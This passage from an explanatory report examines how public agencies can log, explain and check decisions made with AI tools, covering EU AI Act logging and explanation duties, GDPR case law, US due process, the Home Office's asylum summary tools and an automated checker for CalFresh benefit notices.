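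Patterns across cases can also reveal problems that no single record shows. In an invented example from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system finds that patients with abnormal test results did not get timely follow-up, and that their doctors had often used an AI tool to draft the visit notes. To investigate, reviewers need to know which version of the tool was in use and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged. A benefits office could similarly count how often caseworkers approve figures without opening any receipt. Staff may reasonably see this as surveillance, and if managers use the counts to rank them, they may start opening documents just to register a click.

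### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum claims. The Act doesn't govern the office in the running case, which is in the United States.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring how it operates in use. The Article also lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results, but only for remote biometric identification, for example recognising faces in a crowd. For a benefits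 or asylum tool, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" without naming prompts, retrieved passages or raw outputs, so a supplier could try to argue that a much less detailed record than the client's is enough.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs. Providers are the organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for benefits work, where an appeal can concern last year's payments. An office that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have to explain why that period suited the system's purpose.

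The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap. If the supplier stores the raw outputs, the office's own duty may not cover them, so the office should secure access to them in the contract.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that introduces a tool in 2027 and does not change its design might therefore have no logging duty under the Act until August 2030, almost three years after the December 2027 date.

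Some tools may be exempt from these requirements. If a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, the system doesn't count as high-risk, even though its use appears in Annex III. The provider has to document that assessment, and the national authorities can ask to see it. A company that sells a tool for summarising files might well claim this exemption, arguing that a summary only prepares the work of a human decision-maker.

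### Monitoring the Home Office's asylum summaries

In April 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked how the Home Office prevents caseworkers from receiving inaccurate or incomplete asylum summaries. Norris replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks of interviews and decisions include whether staff considered all the documents submitted. Experts continue to test the policy search tool, and staff can report errors to a dedicated inbox. The summary tool had gone into use on 27 April, the day before the answer, and the department was still setting out a similar approach for it.

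The answer doesn't describe anyone checking each summary before a decision-maker sees it, although specialists did this in the pilot. It doesn't mention a case-level log either, though the department may keep one. An error inbox can collect only the mistakes that someone has noticed.

Suppose a quality checker finds that a decision-maker overlooked an arrest the applicant described. To trace the mistake to the summary, the checker would need the text the model received, the summary as it appeared on screen, and the versions of the model and prompt. She would also need to know whether the decision-maker had opened the transcript.

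Reconstructing a case would be harder for someone outside the Home Office. Open Rights Group reports that the department refused a freedom of information request for the prompts and does not plan to tell applicants when it uses the tools in their cases. Applicants who don't know that a summary exists have no reason to ask for the record of how it was produced.

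## When is a trace an adequate reason for a decision?

If the Home Office gave an asylum applicant every record of how its tool summarised her interview, she still wouldn't know why the department refused her claim. She also needs reasons for the decision that are specific enough for her to decide whether to appeal, often without a lawyer and before a deadline.

### What a reason has to contain

To contest a decision, a person needs to know which facts the office found, which rule it applied, and how applying the rule to those facts gives the result. Each part has to be detailed enough to show where a mistake could be. If the office in the running case wrote only "Your medical deduction is $15", the client could not tell whether it had counted her transport costs.

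The four methods supply different parts of a reason:

| Material in the running case | What it contributes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score of 0.78 with attributions | Nothing about her deduction, only why the office reviewed her file | Facts, rule and calculation |
| Link to section 273.9(d)(3) | The rule | Facts and calculation |
| Trace of the rule program | The rule, the values and the calculation | Evidence that the values are true |
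| Case-level log | The source of each value and the person who approved the result | A statement of which entries justify the result |

With the rule, the calculation and the receipts, the office can write an adequate reason in two sentences:

> You are 62, and your February receipts show that you paid $50 for medical care and $40 for transport to medical appointments. Under section 273.9(d)(3) of the federal SNAP regulations, a person aged 60 or over can deduct the part of these costs above $35 a month, so your deduction is $90 − $35 = $55.

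The client can check this reason without knowing that the chatbot, the score or the program exists. If the office had itemised her costs like this in March, it would have listed $0 for transport. She had sent a receipt for $40, so she could have objected then instead of in June. An office can test a draft reason by asking whether the same words would also fit a wrong result. For example, a bare citation of the regulation fits a deduction of $15 as well as one of $55.

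If the office rejects a cost, it has to explain that too. Suppose the caseworker decides that the client's $40 taxi was not a reasonable cost and enters $0. The program's trace would show only the $0, so the caseworker has to add that a $4 bus runs to the clinic and that nothing in the file shows why the client couldn't take it. The client can then reply that she couldn't take the bus because she uses a walking frame.

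A more complete trace can be a worse reason for a decision. If the office sent the client the whole log, she would have to find the missing $40 among prompt versions and model settings. Her adviser might still want the log, for instance to show that the same mistake affected other people.

### Unexplained calculations and due process in the United States

When a state cuts or ends SNAP benefits, federal regulations require it to tell the household, in easily understandable language, what it is doing and why, and to inform the household of its right to a hearing. The US Constitution also forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court applied this protection to welfare benefits and required notice of the reasons before a state ends them. These duties apply whether a caseworker, a formula or a language model worked out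 the amount.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a statistical formula that Idaho's health department used to set individual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When the department cut many of these budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred the department from cutting budgets without adequate notice. The trial court ruled in 2016 that the formula itself violated due process, because flaws in its data and design made the results arbitrary.

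The department could presumably have reproduced any of these budgets by rerunning the formula, but that did not help people who could not see it. Under the 2016 ruling, disclosing the formula would also not have been enough to justify its use. As with Robodebt's averaging, officials could have explained every step correctly and still had no valid reason for the result.

The case is a limited guide to AI. It concerned benefits that people were already legally entitled to, and the court did not have to decide how much an agency must disclose about a language model that only helps a caseworker.

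### Access to the logic of automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, goes further for some automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a dispute that began with a phone contract for €10 a month. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which then failed to explain the assessment properly.

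The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A company could therefore supply a complete trace and still fail in its duty.

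Suppose an office in the EU automatically suspended payments to everyone with an error score of 0.50 or more. It could tell the client that the model used her age and her claim for medical costs, and that without the claim her score would have been 0.30 instead of 0.78. This explanation follows the Court's suggestion about different data. It also gives her a strong argument against the suspension, since she knows the office found no mistake in her file. A counterfactual can thus help a person contest a decision even though it does not justify the decision.

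The words "actually applied" set a strict standard. A LIME attribution may rank the wrong features highest, and a chatbot's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. An organisation that passes on either as its explanation would need evidence that it is accurate.

Trade secrecy is also a weaker defence than the Idaho department hoped. In the EU, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected national rules that generally deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

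This right covers a fairly narrow group of decisions. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* connects it with Article 22(1), which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A caseworker's signature does not necessarily take an agency's score outside that rule. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. On that reasoning, a benefits score that staff almost always follow might count, but the scores in Douglas County, which workers mostly explained away when they disagreed, probably would not.

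### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and other laws can restrict it.

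If this right covered the running case, the two-sentence reason would state the main elements of the decision but not the role of AI. The office would have to add a sentence such as "A language model read the amounts from your receipts, a program calculated the deduction, and a caseworker approved it." In March, that sentence would have given the client's adviser a good idea of where to look for the missing $40.

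It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July did not change it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But the parts of the Act that the regulation postponed to December 2027 include the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

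An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists the uses in question, so the right already exists. An agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. It could also rely on the Act's transitional exemption for systems already in use. The agency's argument seems stronger on the text, but a court might disagree.

Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system in Annex III makes or assists a decision about them, but this duty has been postponed. Someone could therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing that a system was involved in the decision.

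The three sources of law differ mainly in the decisions they cover:

| Source | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| US due process | Government decisions that take away protected benefits, with or without AI | Notice of the reasons and a fair chance to contest them |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
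| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Are the Home Office's asylum tools lawful?

Neither EU right helps an asylum applicant in the UK much. The AI Act does not govern the Home Office, and the UK's data protection rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The applicant has to rely mainly on general public law and on immigration rules that require a refusal of asylum to state its reasons in fact and law.

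The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion, from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The barristers start from the decision-maker's duty to consider all material facts, including the applicant's account and conditions in her country. They argue that the summary tool and the policy search tool can each filter out a material fact because both write new text.

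EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out the public law risks. A decision-maker who relies on a faulty AI summary may overlook relevant evidence or base the decision on a material error of fact. The Home Office may also breach its duty to make reasonable inquiries if it has not properly examined the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, and whether a method without AI would save as much time.

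The barristers are firmest about disclosure. They argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that the department is using AI and how, and to receive the summaries. They consider the failure to tell applicants "likely to be unlawful". They argue most strongly for disclosing the interview summary, because the applicant knows what she said and can correct mistakes in the summary.

The department's position, which Norris set out in Parliament, is that the tools only assist a human decision-maker, who must still read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reply that human approval doesn't solve the problem if a tool has already shaped what the person reads. They also report that caseworkers don't have to check the AI's text against the source. This is compatible with Norris's answer, because a decision-maker can read a whole transcript without comparing it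 with the summary line by line.

Alsherif and Deen report that the department also admitted, in answer to a parliamentary question, that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook. It referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place in 2024, before the Playbook appeared in February 2025, but the department fully introduced both tools afterwards. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, so the briefing is not independent support for the opinion. No court ruling on the tools appears to be public yet, and the barristers had to work from published information.

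A summary can shape a decision without appearing in its reasons. Suppose an applicant tells her interviewer about two arrests, but the interview summary mentions only one and describes her account as "vague about dates". The decision-maker reads the summary and forms a view before turning to the transcript. In the refusal letter, the decision-maker writes that a single arrest doesn't show a continuing risk and that the applicant was vague about dates. The letter cites the right pages of the transcript but doesn't mention the summary.

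The applicant can contest the missing arrest, because she knows what she said and can point to the page. The word "vague" is harder to contest. With only the transcript, the decision-maker might have reached the same view, or might have seen a frightened person who remembered seasons instead of dates. The applicant can argue that her answers were clear enough, but she can't tell from the letter that a model had described them as vague before the decision-maker read them.

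The rule that staff must read all the evidence reduces this risk but does not remove it. A decision-maker who has formed a view from a summary may explain away a transcript that conflicts with it, as Douglas County's workers did with scores. The time users saved in the pilot also suggests that the summaries changed how they read transcripts.

The department could answer that applicants have never had a right to see every note or briefing in an official's file. English courts accept that a minister can base a decision on a civil servant's summary, as long as it includes everything the law requires the minister to consider. But nobody outside the department can tell whether an AI summary meets that condition without seeing it.

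The barristers' case for disclosure is therefore stronger than any general claim that decisions made with the tools are unlawful, because the lawfulness of a particular refusal may depend on what the decision-maker read and overlooked. Sending applicants the summary with the transcript would take little effort, and many could spot an omission faster than a quality checker.

### Checking decision notices automatically

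A reviewer who can't find out how a decision came about can still compare the stated reason with the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried to automate this comparison for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the system combines a neural network, here a language model, with explicit logical rules. It works in four steps:

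1. Software divides the CalFresh regulations into provisions and builds a fixed vocabulary from them, with terms such as "gross income" and "household size".
2. OpenAI's model o1 translates each provision into a logical rule, which the system stores with its section number.
3. For each case, o1 translates the agency's explanation into the same vocabulary, and the system adds the facts and the outcome.
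4. A solver checks whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it lists a small set of provisions involved in the conflict.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The system used a rule that nobody with income above $2,082 is eligible. The outcome "not eligible" was consistent with that rule, so the notice passed. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the provision on the income limit.

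They tested the system this way on 50 cases from California's published hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. For each case, the solver checked the original outcome and the reversed one. It correctly classified 90 percent of the student cases and all of the others.

The system was worse at identifying the provision behind a contradiction. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of listed provisions that are right with the share of right provisions that are listed. Scores ranged from 0.83 for citizenship to 0.51 for income, where 1 is perfect. If the system always included the right provision, a score of 0.51 would mean that only about one in three listed provisions was right.

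The test was also easy, because a reversed notice amounts to "Your income is too high, so we have approved your benefits", which any reader would question. Reversed outcomes therefore cannot support Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's claim that their method reveals violations even when an explanation looks reasonable to a human reader. A real notice might contain a less obvious error, such as applying last year's limit or overlooking an exception. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that the controlled cases leave out much of the complexity of real decisions.

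A notice can also pass the check without telling the person enough to contest it. The San Diego notice, as the researchers quote it, stated only that "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". It gave neither the man's income nor the limit. At his hearing he did not dispute the amounts, but said someone had told him his unemployment benefits would not count. A notice that listed both sources of income would have shown him where he and the county disagreed.

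Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a failed check means the explanation is legally inadequate, not that the person qualifies for benefits. Their system cannot fully represent standards that need judgement, such as whether the cost of a taxi was reasonable. If o1 misreads a notice, the solver will check the wrong claim. The researchers have not yet tried the system inside an agency, but they suggest that offices could use it before sending notices and lawyers could use it in appeals.

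In the running case, the system should reject a notice that denied the deduction because the client is 62, since the regulation allows the deduction from age 60. The system would probably accept a notice that listed $50 for medical care, $0 for transport and a deduction of $15. Those amounts agree with the rule, and the facts would not include the $40 receipt if the office supplied them from its own record.
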